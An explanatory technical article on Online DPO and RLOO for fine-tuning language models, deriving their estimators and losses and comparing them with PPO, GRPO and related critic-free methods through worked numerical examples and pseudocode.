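# Online DPO and RLOO: training language models on their own fresh responses without a learned value function

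## What problem do Online DPO and RLOO solve?

Online DPO (an online form of Direct Preference Optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) are two methods for fine-tuning a language model with a reward signal. Developers use such methods in post-training, after the model's initial training on large amounts of text, to push it towards responses that people prefer or that pass some check. For years the usual algorithm was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a second network to predict how much reward a response will earn. Online DPO and RLOO drop that network and instead train the model by comparing several responses that its current version writes to the same prompt.

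Suppose a model is asked to summarise a forum post in one sentence. It writes four summaries, which a scoring model rates 7, 5, 4 and 0. RLOO subtracts from each score the average of the other three. It then raises the probability of summaries with a positive result and lowers the probability of those with a negative result, in proportion to the size of the result. Online DPO takes two of the summaries, say those rated 7 and 0, and labels the first as preferred and the second as rejected. It then adjusts the model to make the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one, without using the scores again.

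Online DPO and RLOO are separate algorithms with different loss functions, and a developer would normally pick one or the other. Both judge each response against the model's other responses to the same prompt. RLOO does this by subtracting a number called a baseline from each response's reward. Online DPO doesn't need a baseline because it uses only which response in a pair scored higher, and adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change that.

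Online DPO and RLOO both took their present form for language models in 2024. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that the leave-one-out estimator, which dates from 2019, could replace PPO. DPO, introduced in 2023, learns from a fixed dataset of pairs of responses. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead applied it to pairs that the model generated during training.

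### Reward, reference model and objective

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities.

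The reward r(x, y) is a single number for a finished response. It often comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons. People mark the better of two responses, and developers fit the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts those choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, a difference of 0 means a 50% chance that a person prefers the first response, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) connects this assumption to older research on how people make choices, such as which urban transport to use.

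The alternative is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the response. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of reward in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For everyday requests from logged ChatGPT conversations, they scored responses with an open reward model, Athene-RM-8B. For maths problems, they used a program that compares the final answer with the known one, treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equivalent, and returns only right or wrong. A rule-based reward can have more than two values. Zeng and colleagues describe one reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that gave 1 or −1 for a response's format and between −2 and 2 for its answer.

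Both methods can use either a reward model or a checker. RLOO uses the scores directly, while DPO needs pairs of responses. With a reward model, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With a checker, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and skipped any maths problem where the responses were all correct or all incorrect. RLOO gets no training signal from such a problem either, because each reward equals the average of the others.

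Maximising the reward alone tends to go wrong. A reward model is a fallible stand-in for human judgement, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in its training data. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, the reference model π_ref, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The standard objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

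where E is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself samples, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). That makes it possible to fold the penalty into the reward of each response:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

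If fine-tuning has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the log-ratio is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.23. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because without it the model's text loses coherence. But Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many teams training reasoning models on verifiable rewards now switch it off. This is plausible where a program checks the answer and there is no learned scorer to exploit.

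Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution to the objective, which is to multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the better response 73% of the time, and with β = 0.1, more than 99.9% of the time. For real text, the solution is impractical to compute directly because rescaling requires a sum over every response the model could write. DPO avoids this by working with pairs of responses, where the sum cancels. RLOO and PPO use samples to move towards the solution step by step.

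### REINFORCE, and why it is noisy

To climb, an algorithm needs the gradient of the average reward, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The difficulty is that the parameters act on the reward only through the choice of which text to sample, and nobody can differentiate through a sampled sentence. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, avoids this with one line of calculus. For a single prompt, the average reward is a sum over responses:

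J = Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y)

Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, one can replace ∇π by π · ∇log π when taking the gradient:

∇J = Σ R(x, y) · ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so sampling can estimate it. The recipe is to draw a response, score it, and raise its log-probability in proportion to the score. Nothing in it requires the derivative of the reward, which is why a right-or-wrong check on a maths answer works as well as a smooth score. (R does contain the policy, through the KL penalty, but the extra term that this creates averages to zero, so implementations can treat R as a fixed number.)

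On average the estimate is correct. From a handful of samples it can be badly off, and the remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the average gradient alone, because

E[ b · ∇log π(y|x) ] = b · Σ ∇π(y|x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline b can vary between prompts, but it must not depend on the response it is used to evaluate, or we could not move b outside the sum.

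A toy example shows how much this can matter. A model chooses between responses A and B with equal probability, and raising its only parameter makes A more likely. At this setting, ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A has a reward of 11 and B has a reward of 10, so the true gradient is 0.25, which slightly favours A. With raw rewards, a single sample gives an estimate of 5.5 for A or −5 for B, so half of all updates are large steps towards the worse response. Each update would need about 440 samples to reduce the typical error to the size of the true gradient. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the rewards removes the noise, because a sample of A then gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a sample of B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25.

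The baseline in real training is never that perfect, but noise still slows learning in the same way, because a developer must either take smaller steps or draw more samples per step. Lambert adds that the problem is worse when rewards are sparse, with most samples scoring exactly 0 or 1 rather than clustering around a middle value.

The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected. The simplest baseline is a running average of all past rewards. It takes almost no computation, but it ignores the prompt. Because nearly all answers to easy questions score well and nearly all answers to hard ones score badly, much of the remaining variation reflects the question's difficulty rather than the response's quality. A better baseline is the expected reward for the particular prompt. PPO trains a network to predict it, while RLOO estimates it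 from the model's other answers to the same prompt.

### What PPO adds, and what it costs

PPO treats each token as a separate action. Only the last token of the response receives the reward model's score, and every other token receives just its share of the KL penalty. The value function, also called the critic, is usually another copy of the language model with a different output layer. At every token it predicts the reward still to come, and PPO trains it on the rewards that actually follow.

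In an example from Lambert, the final reward is 0.73, and the critic's prediction rises from 0.45 at the first position to 0.73 at the last. The advantage is therefore 0.28 at the first position and zero at the last. This gives PPO an estimate of where the response went well or badly, which a method with one advantage per response lacks.

PPO also limits the size of each update. Generating text is slow, so implementations commonly take between one and four gradient steps on each batch of responses before sampling again. After the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time, and maximises

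min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the token's advantage and clip holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by a fifth. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the gradient stays in force and can pull it back.

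PPO holds up to four models in memory at once, as Ahmadian and colleagues count them: the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model. If each has seven billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 56 gigabytes. The policy and the critic need more memory because both are being trained, and the optimiser stores extra values for each. A program that checks answers can replace the reward model, and setting β to zero removes the need for the reference model, but PPO always needs its critic.

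RLOO and Online DPO don't need a critic in any setting, but they still need a scorer. Offline DPO can train on a stored dataset with no reward model in memory, whereas Online DPO needs a judge to compare the pairs of responses it generates. Guo and colleagues used a larger language model as the judge, prompting it to choose the better of two responses.

Ahmadian and colleagues think PPO's critic isn't worth the memory it uses. Researchers designed PPO for agents that start from random behaviour, where gradient noise can wreck training. A language model has already had extensive training before this stage, so at each step it puts most of its probability on a few tokens, and they expect the noise to be tolerable. They also object to treating each token as a separate action, because no real reward exists for half a response, and prefer to treat the whole response as one action.

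PPO's critic can also bias the gradient. PPO usually uses the critic's predictions in place of part of the actual outcome, which reduces noise but carries the critic's errors into the update. A critic used only as a baseline would not bias the gradient, however poor its predictions. The case for dropping the critic is weaker when it matters a great deal which parts of a response determined its reward. If a long proof has a single wrong step, for example, RLOO would penalize every token of the proof equally.

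### Fresh responses and fresh labels

Five terms describe where the training responses come from, and the literature does not use them consistently.

Learning is on-policy when the current policy generates the responses it trains on. For example, the model samples four summaries, and the next update uses those four. Learning is off-policy when the responses come from any other source, such as another company's model or an earlier version of the model being trained. Guo and colleagues point out that even a dataset sampled from the model's own starting point becomes off-policy after the first update, because that update changes the policy.

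The other three terms describe how often the developer refreshes the model that generates responses. Lanchantin and colleagues use s for the number of updates between refreshes. In offline training (s = ∞), the developer generates every response before the first update and never refreshes the model. Semi-online training refreshes it periodically. With s = 10, for example, a response may come from a model up to nine updates old. Online training refreshes the model after every update (s = 1), so each update uses responses from the latest parameters.

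*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "online DPO" loosely, for iterative schemes that keep training a model on newly generated data, including ones that train on a whole dataset before generating the next. Guo and colleagues also apply "online" to the feedback, which must come from a judge that is available during training. They accept that online training can be partly off-policy, for instance if a developer mixes stored pairs with new ones. From here on, Online DPO means DPO on pairs that the current policy has just produced and that a judge labels during training.

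Responses and the feedback on them can become outdated separately. Suppose a team collects human comparisons in January, trains a reward model on them, and in June uses it to score responses the policy has just written. The responses and scores are new, but the human judgements behind the scores are five months old and concern text from a different model. Guo and colleagues still class this as online feedback. They also warn that it solves only part of the problem, because the reward model has to rate responses unlike those it was trained on, and the mismatch can grow as the policy changes.

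The opposite combination, fresh labels on stale responses, is also possible if a team pays new annotators to re-rank a stored dataset. Even excellent labels might then provide no information about the mistakes that the current model makes.

A maths checker largely avoids the ageing problem, because it compares each answer with a known solution and isn't trained on earlier responses. Guo and colleagues prompt a language model to judge each new pair, which avoids the reward model's dependence on one old set of comparisons. But the judge's preferences still come from its own training, and no human has looked at the new responses.

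## How does RLOO build a baseline from its own samples?

RLOO samples k responses to a prompt, scores them all, and compares each response's score with a baseline, the average score of the other k − 1. It therefore uses each response both to train the model and to compute the baselines for the others.

### From route planning to language models

The usual reference for the method is *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019), a workshop paper on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of places. Kool and colleagues trained a network that takes 20 locations as input and outputs a tour one stop at a time, much as a language model generates tokens. The common practice was to sample one tour per set of locations. They sampled several and compared each tour's length with the lengths of the others, and the network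 reached the same performance with less training data. This also saved computation, because the part of the network that processes the locations runs only once per set, however many tours the other part generates.

The idea is older than that paper. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021), which already uses the name RLOO, cites a 2014 work by Salimans and Knowles alongside Kool's. Kool, van Hoof and Welling's follow-up, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), credits Mnih and Rezende (2016) with averaging the other samples.

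The follow-up proposed a more elaborate estimator, which never samples the same output twice and corrects for the dependence this creates, and compared it with leave-one-out. In one test, Kool and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient for a network that compresses images into a code of 20 symbols, using four samples per image. The log variance was 13.81 for plain REINFORCE, 7.06 for leave-one-out and 7.05 for the elaborate estimator. If the logarithm is natural, leave-one-out cut the variance by a factor of about 850 compared with plain REINFORCE. The elaborate estimator was clearly better only with a much smaller set of possible outputs, where duplicates are common.

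Language models, by contrast, rarely generate the same response twice. Even if a model gave its most likely token a 60% chance at every step, it would generate the 60-token response made up of those tokens only about once in 20 trillion samples. Duplicates are a problem only for very short or nearly certain answers, so the simple version loses little.

Ahmadian and colleagues applied an existing estimator to language models in 2024 without changing it, although *RLOO Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, credits them with proposing the algorithm.

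### The formula, and why it is right on average

Write R_i for the reward of response y_i, including its KL penalty. RLOO computes the advantage

A_i = R_i − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

and estimates the gradient as

(1/k) · Σ_i A_i · ∇log π(y_i|x)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true gradient. To see this, take any one reward R_j in the baseline of a different response y_i. The model sampled the two responses independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

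E[ R_j · ∇log π(y_i|x) ] = E[R_j] · E[ ∇log π(y_i|x) ] = E[R_j] · 0 = 0

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, whatever the parameters. Every baseline term therefore averages to zero, leaving ordinary REINFORCE averaged over k samples.

The proof holds only if the responses are independent and come from the same distribution whose log-probability we differentiate. Discarding duplicates makes the responses dependent, and sampling at a lower temperature changes the distribution they come from. The proof also fails if a judge scores each response by its rank in the group, because y_i then influences the other responses' scores.

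There is a second way to write the advantage. Let m be the mean of all k rewards. The other rewards sum to k·m − R_i, so

A_i = R_i − (k·m − R_i)/(k − 1) = (k/(k − 1)) · (R_i − m)

Leaving a response out of its own baseline thus has the same effect as leaving it in and multiplying the result by k/(k − 1). Suppose four responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5, and the factor is 4/3:

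| Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.133 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | −0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | −0.400 |

The advantages always sum to zero, so RLOO raises the probability of some responses and lowers that of others unless all the rewards are equal. Here, it slightly raises the probability of a response with a reward of 0.6, but it would lower it in a group whose other members all scored 0.9.

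RLOO's baseline matters when a reward has several levels. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) trained models on maths problems using RLOO with 32 responses per prompt. A correct answer earned 100 points, a wrong answer in the requested format earned 10, and anything else earned 0. Suppose that early in training half the responses to a problem earn 10 and half earn 0. The well-formatted wrong answers then have an advantage of about +5, so the model learns the format. If later 8 of the 32 responses are correct, 20 are wrong but well formatted and 4 earn nothing, a well-formatted wrong answer still earns 10 points but has an advantage of about −22. This change needs no manual schedule because the baseline rises as the model improves.

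### How much noise it removes

The earlier toy model picks response A (reward 11) or B (reward 10) with equal probability. Its ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient is 0.25.

Without a baseline, the estimate from one sample has a variance of 27.56. Averaging two samples halves that to 13.78. RLOO with k = 2 has only these outcomes:

| Samples | Probability | Advantages | Gradient estimate |
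|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1/4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| B and B | 1/4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/2 | +1 for A, −1 for B | 0.5 |

The average is 0.25, as it should be, and the variance is 0.0625, about 220 times lower than without a baseline for the same two samples. The estimate is never negative, so no update moves the model towards the worse response.

The toy example overstates the baseline's benefit because its rewards are far from zero and close together. With rewards of 1 and 0 and two samples, the baseline doubles the variance, from 0.031 for a plain average to 0.0625 for RLOO. The two methods tie at k = 3, and at k = 4 RLOO has the lower variance, 0.010 against 0.016.

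A baseline from only one other response is noisy. If rewards on a prompt have variance σ², the mean of the k − 1 other rewards has variance σ²/(k − 1), and the advantage has variance σ² · k/(k − 1). Compared with a perfect baseline, that is double the variance at k = 2, a third more at k = 4 and 3% more at k = 32. Beyond a handful of responses, the baseline hardly improves, and further samples help mainly because the gradient averages over more of them. More samples also take longer to generate, which Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge as the method's main drawback.

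### One action per response

RLOO gives every token in a response the same advantage, A_i, because the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and multiplying the sum by A_i multiplies each term by A_i.

Ahmadian and colleagues defend this by pointing out that text generation has no outside source of chance. In a game, the same move can lead to different positions, and it helps to evaluate the positions along the way. When a language model picks a token, the next state is always the old text plus that token. The problem therefore reduces to a bandit, a decision problem with a single step, in which the model receives a prompt, produces a response and gets a reward.

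Treating tokens as separate actions would not change the average gradient. The scorer's reward arrives only at the end, so every token would receive the same final score. The two methods' scores differ only in the KL penalty, because a token-by-token method can ignore the penalty on earlier tokens, which a later token cannot affect. RLOO includes that penalty, which adds some noise to the gradient but does not change its average. The token-level view allows a separate baseline at each position, which helps only if a critic can predict the reward well from a partial response.

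To test this, Ahmadian and colleagues compared whole-response REINFORCE, using a moving-average baseline, with a token-level policy gradient that learns its baseline. REINFORCE's win rate was about the same or slightly higher on all three combinations of model and dataset. They also found that, after the first token, a fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of its probability on a single token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

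Those responses were short, and each had one reward at the end. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test leave-one-out baselines with rewards for partial responses. The determinism argument also weakens when a model calls a search engine or runs code midway, because the results come from outside the model. RLOO remains unbiased in that case if the gradient covers only the tokens the model wrote, but each response still gets a single score, which now depends on a longer and less predictable chain of events.

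### The KL penalty inside the reward

RLOO subtracts the KL penalty from each reward before it computes any baseline. In the earlier example with four rewards, if training has made the best response about 55 times as probable as under the reference model, its log-ratio is 4. With β = 0.1, its reward falls from 1.0 to 0.6. If the other three probabilities haven't changed, the rewards are now 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The advantages are 0.267, 0.267, −0.267 and −0.267, so the best response no longer has a larger advantage than the runner-up.

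The penalty changes the advantages only if it differs between responses in a group. If all four responses had a log-ratio of 4, each reward would fall by 0.4, and the advantages would be the same as without a penalty.

### What the PPO ablations show

Ahmadian and colleagues also removed parts of PPO one at a time. They began with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the rule by which PPO combines actual rewards with the critic's predictions. Its setting λ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a response has two tokens, the critic predicts 0.45 before the first and 0.50 before the second, and the final reward is 0.73. Ignoring the KL penalty, the first token's advantage is

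(0.50 − 0.45) + λ · (0.73 − 0.50)

With λ = 1, the advantage estimate is 0.28, the actual reward minus the initial prediction. With λ = 0, it is 0.05 and depends entirely on the critic. Lowering λ therefore reduces noise but increases bias.

On a Llama-7B model trained on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, the reward fell with each reduction in λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so the added bias hurt more than the lower noise helped. This is evidence against replacing outcomes with the critic's predictions, but not against using a critic as a baseline, since the best run, with λ = 1, still subtracted the critic's prediction. A better-trained critic might also have lowered the reward less at low λ.

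Clipping, PPO's limit on the size of updates, was active less than 5% of the time on average across all the datasets and models tested. Turning it off did no harm, and also removing the probability ratio, with λ = 1, if anything helped slightly.

The training setup largely explains this. They took two gradient steps on each batch of responses at a low learning rate, one millionth, so the policy barely changed between generating the responses and learning from them. Clipping is meant for cases where the policy has changed a lot. The result supports dropping clipping when responses are fresh, but gives little guidance for a system that reuses each batch many times.

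### Other ways to do without a critic

Several other methods also replace the critic with simple arithmetic, and two of them differ from RLOO only in the baseline they subtract from the reward. One subtracts a moving average of past rewards on all prompts. The other, ReMax, subtracts the reward of the greedy response, which the model produces by taking its most probable token at every step. Neither baseline depends on the sampled response, so both leave the average gradient unchanged and affect only its noise. ReMax has to generate an extra response that it doesn't train on, whereas RLOO trains on every response it generates.

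GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the closest relative. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page traces it to *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning by Shao and colleagues. GRPO computes

A_i = (R_i − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all k rewards in the group. For the four rewards above, s is 0.33 and the advantages are 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90.

GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward. ModelScope's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, a guide in an open-source training library, correctly notes that this introduces bias. The bias is harmless in itself because it only multiplies the true gradient by (k − 1)/k on average, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. It matters only if the loss also contains a separate KL term, because it then weakens the reward relative to the penalty.

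GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which has a larger effect. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 1 and 0, and two responses to another score 0.51 and 0.49. RLOO gives advantages of ±1 on the first prompt and ±0.02 on the second. GRPO gives ±1 on both. The division only rescales the advantages within each group, but it changes the relative weights of the prompts in a batch, and this changes the direction of the combined update.

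With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If 4 of 8 responses to one prompt are correct and 1 of 8 to another, the absolute advantages on the second prompt sum to 44% of those on the first under RLOO and 66% under GRPO. This extra weight may be desirable if rare successes on hard problems are especially informative, but the update no longer estimates the gradient of the average reward.

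The original GRPO loss also divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which again changes the gradient's direction. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a configuration for Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops both divisions. On fresh responses and without a KL penalty, Dr. GRPO's gradient is a constant multiple of RLOO's.

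REINFORCE++ normalises over the whole batch, in its basic form by subtracting the batch's mean reward and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Every prompt gets the same divisor, so the prompts' relative weights don't change. But the batch mean doesn't account for how hard each prompt is, so it removes less noise than a per-prompt baseline.

| Method | Subtracts | Divides by | Effect on the average reward gradient |
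|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Mean of past rewards | Nothing | None |
| ReMax | Reward of the greedy response | Nothing | None |
| RLOO | Mean of the other k − 1 rewards | Nothing | None |
| Dr. GRPO | Mean of all k rewards | Nothing that varies | Rescales it by (k − 1)/k |
| REINFORCE++ | Mean of the batch | Standard deviation of the batch | Almost purely rescales it |
| GRPO | Mean of all k rewards | Standard deviation of the group, and response length | Changes its direction |

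GRPO and RLOO also apply the KL penalty differently. RLOO includes it in the reward and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term and differentiates it. On average, differentiating GRPO's estimate of the penalty gives the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, rather than the usual divergence from the policy to the reference model. The two divergences are nearly the same while the policy is close to the reference model, but they differ more as the policy moves away from it.

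RLOO and GRPO differ little in software. ModelScope runs RLOO on its GRPO trainer by changing two settings, one for the advantage calculation and one for where the KL penalty is applied.

### One training step, and the current TRL trainer

A single step of RLOO looks like this:

```
for each prompt x in the batch:
    sample k responses y_1 ... y_k from the policy
    for each response y_i:
        log_ratio = log π(y_i|x) − log π_ref(y_i|x)
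        R_i = r(x, y_i) − β · log_ratio        # treat as a fixed number
    total = R_1 + ... + R_k
    for each response y_i:
        A_i = R_i − (total − R_i) / (k − 1)    # treat as a fixed number

loss = − average of A_i · log π(y_i|x) over all prompts and responses
update the policy with one gradient step on the loss
```

Unless the code follows the two comments, automatic differentiation will also compute gradients through the policy's probabilities inside the penalty, and the result will no longer be the estimator above.

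TRL's trainer follows the same steps, according to its documentation. Its developers rewrote it in version 0.22 to match their GRPO trainer, and its defaults differ from the 2024 experiments in several ways:

| Setting | Ahmadian and colleagues | TRL default |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| KL strength β | 0.03 for summaries, 0.10 for dialogue | 0.05 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 2 | 1 |
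| Learning rate | One millionth, constant after a warm-up | One millionth, falling linearly, no warm-up |
| Scorer | Reward model | Any reward model or function, or a sum of several |

Hugging Face's largest addition to the 2024 estimator is a clipped probability ratio. If a developer takes several gradient steps on one batch, the responses become outdated, and the ratio corrects for this much as it does in PPO, with clipping at 0.8 and 1.2. With the default of one step, the ratio is exactly 1 and the update is plain REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline.

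PPO computes its ratio for each token, while TRL's RLOO trainer computes one ratio for the whole response, so small changes multiply. If each of 200 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, the response becomes 22% more probable, which exceeds the clipping limit. A developer who reuses batches may therefore see clipping far more often than the 5% that Ahmadian and colleagues saw with PPO.

The trainer computes the KL penalty over the whole response; the rewrite removed an earlier option to compute it per token. An optional setting, off by default, normalises advantages across the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, much as REINFORCE++ does. The default of two responses per prompt is the smallest possible group. With right-or-wrong rewards, both responses to many prompts get the same score, so those rewards provide no learning signal.

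## How does Online DPO learn from pairs of fresh responses?

Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current policy has just generated. The loss contains the probabilities of the two responses but no reward. Lowering it should still maximise a reward under a KL penalty, because the loss comes from rearranging the solution to that penalised objective.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

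For a single prompt, the objective is to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, sets out the algebra in full. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ] = E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The inner denominator, π_ref · exp(r/β), is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't generally sum to one over all responses. If Z(x) is its sum, dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

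π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise then equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, we only need to minimise the KL divergence. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula in reverse. Instead of looking for the best policy under a known reward, they looked for the reward under which a given policy is the best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

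r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The first term is β times the log-ratio, which is easy to compute from the two models. The second term contains Z(x), which is impractical to compute but depends only on the prompt.

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 is σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

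P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( β · log( π*(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x) ) − β · log( π*(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x) ) )

In the earlier example, two equally likely responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, so their log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Adding log Z, which is 0.62 here, to each log-ratio recovers the rewards. Log Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the log-ratios alone are enough to find the difference of 1.

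Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so ignoring Z changes neither. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward has an equivalent of the form β times a log-ratio. They call this quantity the implicit reward because any policy defines one through its own probabilities.

What remains is to replace π* with the policy in training and fit it to observed preferences, as one would fit a reward model. Write h_w for the log-ratio of the preferred response and h_l for that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is

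loss = −log σ( β · (h_w − h_l) )

### The gradient and its weight

Call β · (h_w − h_l) the margin. Differentiating the loss gives

∇loss = −β · σ(−margin) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) )

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal weight on each. The factor σ(−margin) scales the step by the probability of the wrong order under the implicit reward, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

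Suppose β = 0.1, the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3. Training has made the first about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the second about a twentieth as probable. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, which gives a margin of 0.5, a loss of 0.474 and a weight of 0.378. Other pairs compare as follows:

| Log-ratio of preferred | Log-ratio of rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
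|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | −8 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| +10 | −10 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The first row describes the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical and every pair has a weight of one half. The third row has the same loss as the second, even though both responses have become less probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

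With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.1 only when the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by about 22. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so small changes per token can produce a gap this large. If both responses have 100 tokens, the gap reaches 22 when each token of the preferred response becomes about 12% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 10% less probable.

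Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without the weight can make a language model degenerate. This makes sense, because every pair would then keep affecting the model's updates at full strength, no matter how well the model had learned it.

### The algorithm, line by line

Guo and colleagues call their method online AI feedback. It works with several losses on pairs, and with the DPO loss a training step looks like this:

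```
sample a prompt x
sample responses y_1 and y_2 from the policy
p = judge's probability that y_1 is better, averaged over both orders
if p > 0.5:  y_w, y_l = y_1, y_2        # treat as fixed text
else:        y_w, y_l = y_2, y_1
h_w = log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)
h_l = log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)
loss = −log σ( β · (h_w − h_l) )
update the policy with one gradient step on the loss
```

Online DPO needs prompts but no stored responses. Guo and colleagues took three existing preference datasets, one of forum posts to summarise and two of conversations with an assistant, and kept only the prompts. In most experiments, the policy started as a supervised fine-tuned version of PaLM 2-XS, the smallest Google model they used. The supervised fine-tuning used example responses, and the resulting model also served as the reference.

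They sampled responses at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the text slightly less random than samples from the policy's own distribution. This would bias RLOO's gradient estimate, which requires samples from that distribution. The DPO derivation doesn't require this, because the Bradley–Terry formula holds for any two responses to the same prompt, however they were generated. The sampling distribution still determines which comparisons the policy learns from.

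The judge was PaLM 2-L, a much larger model. For summaries, its prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, included the post and both summaries, and instructed the judge to answer 1 or 2. Guo and colleagues took the judge's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", rather than a written answer, and rescaled them to sum to one.

Language models tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the judge evaluates each pair in both orders. Suppose it gives a summary a 70% chance of being better when that summary comes first, and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so that summary becomes the preferred response. The DPO loss ignores the margin, so an average of 99% would give the same loss.

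The update uses β = 0.1, batches of 128 and a learning rate of half a millionth.

### What the stop-gradient leaves out

In Online DPO, the policy's parameters affect the loss by setting the log-ratios of the two responses and by determining which responses the policy is likely to write. Offline DPO has only the first effect because its responses are fixed, and RLOO relies on the second.

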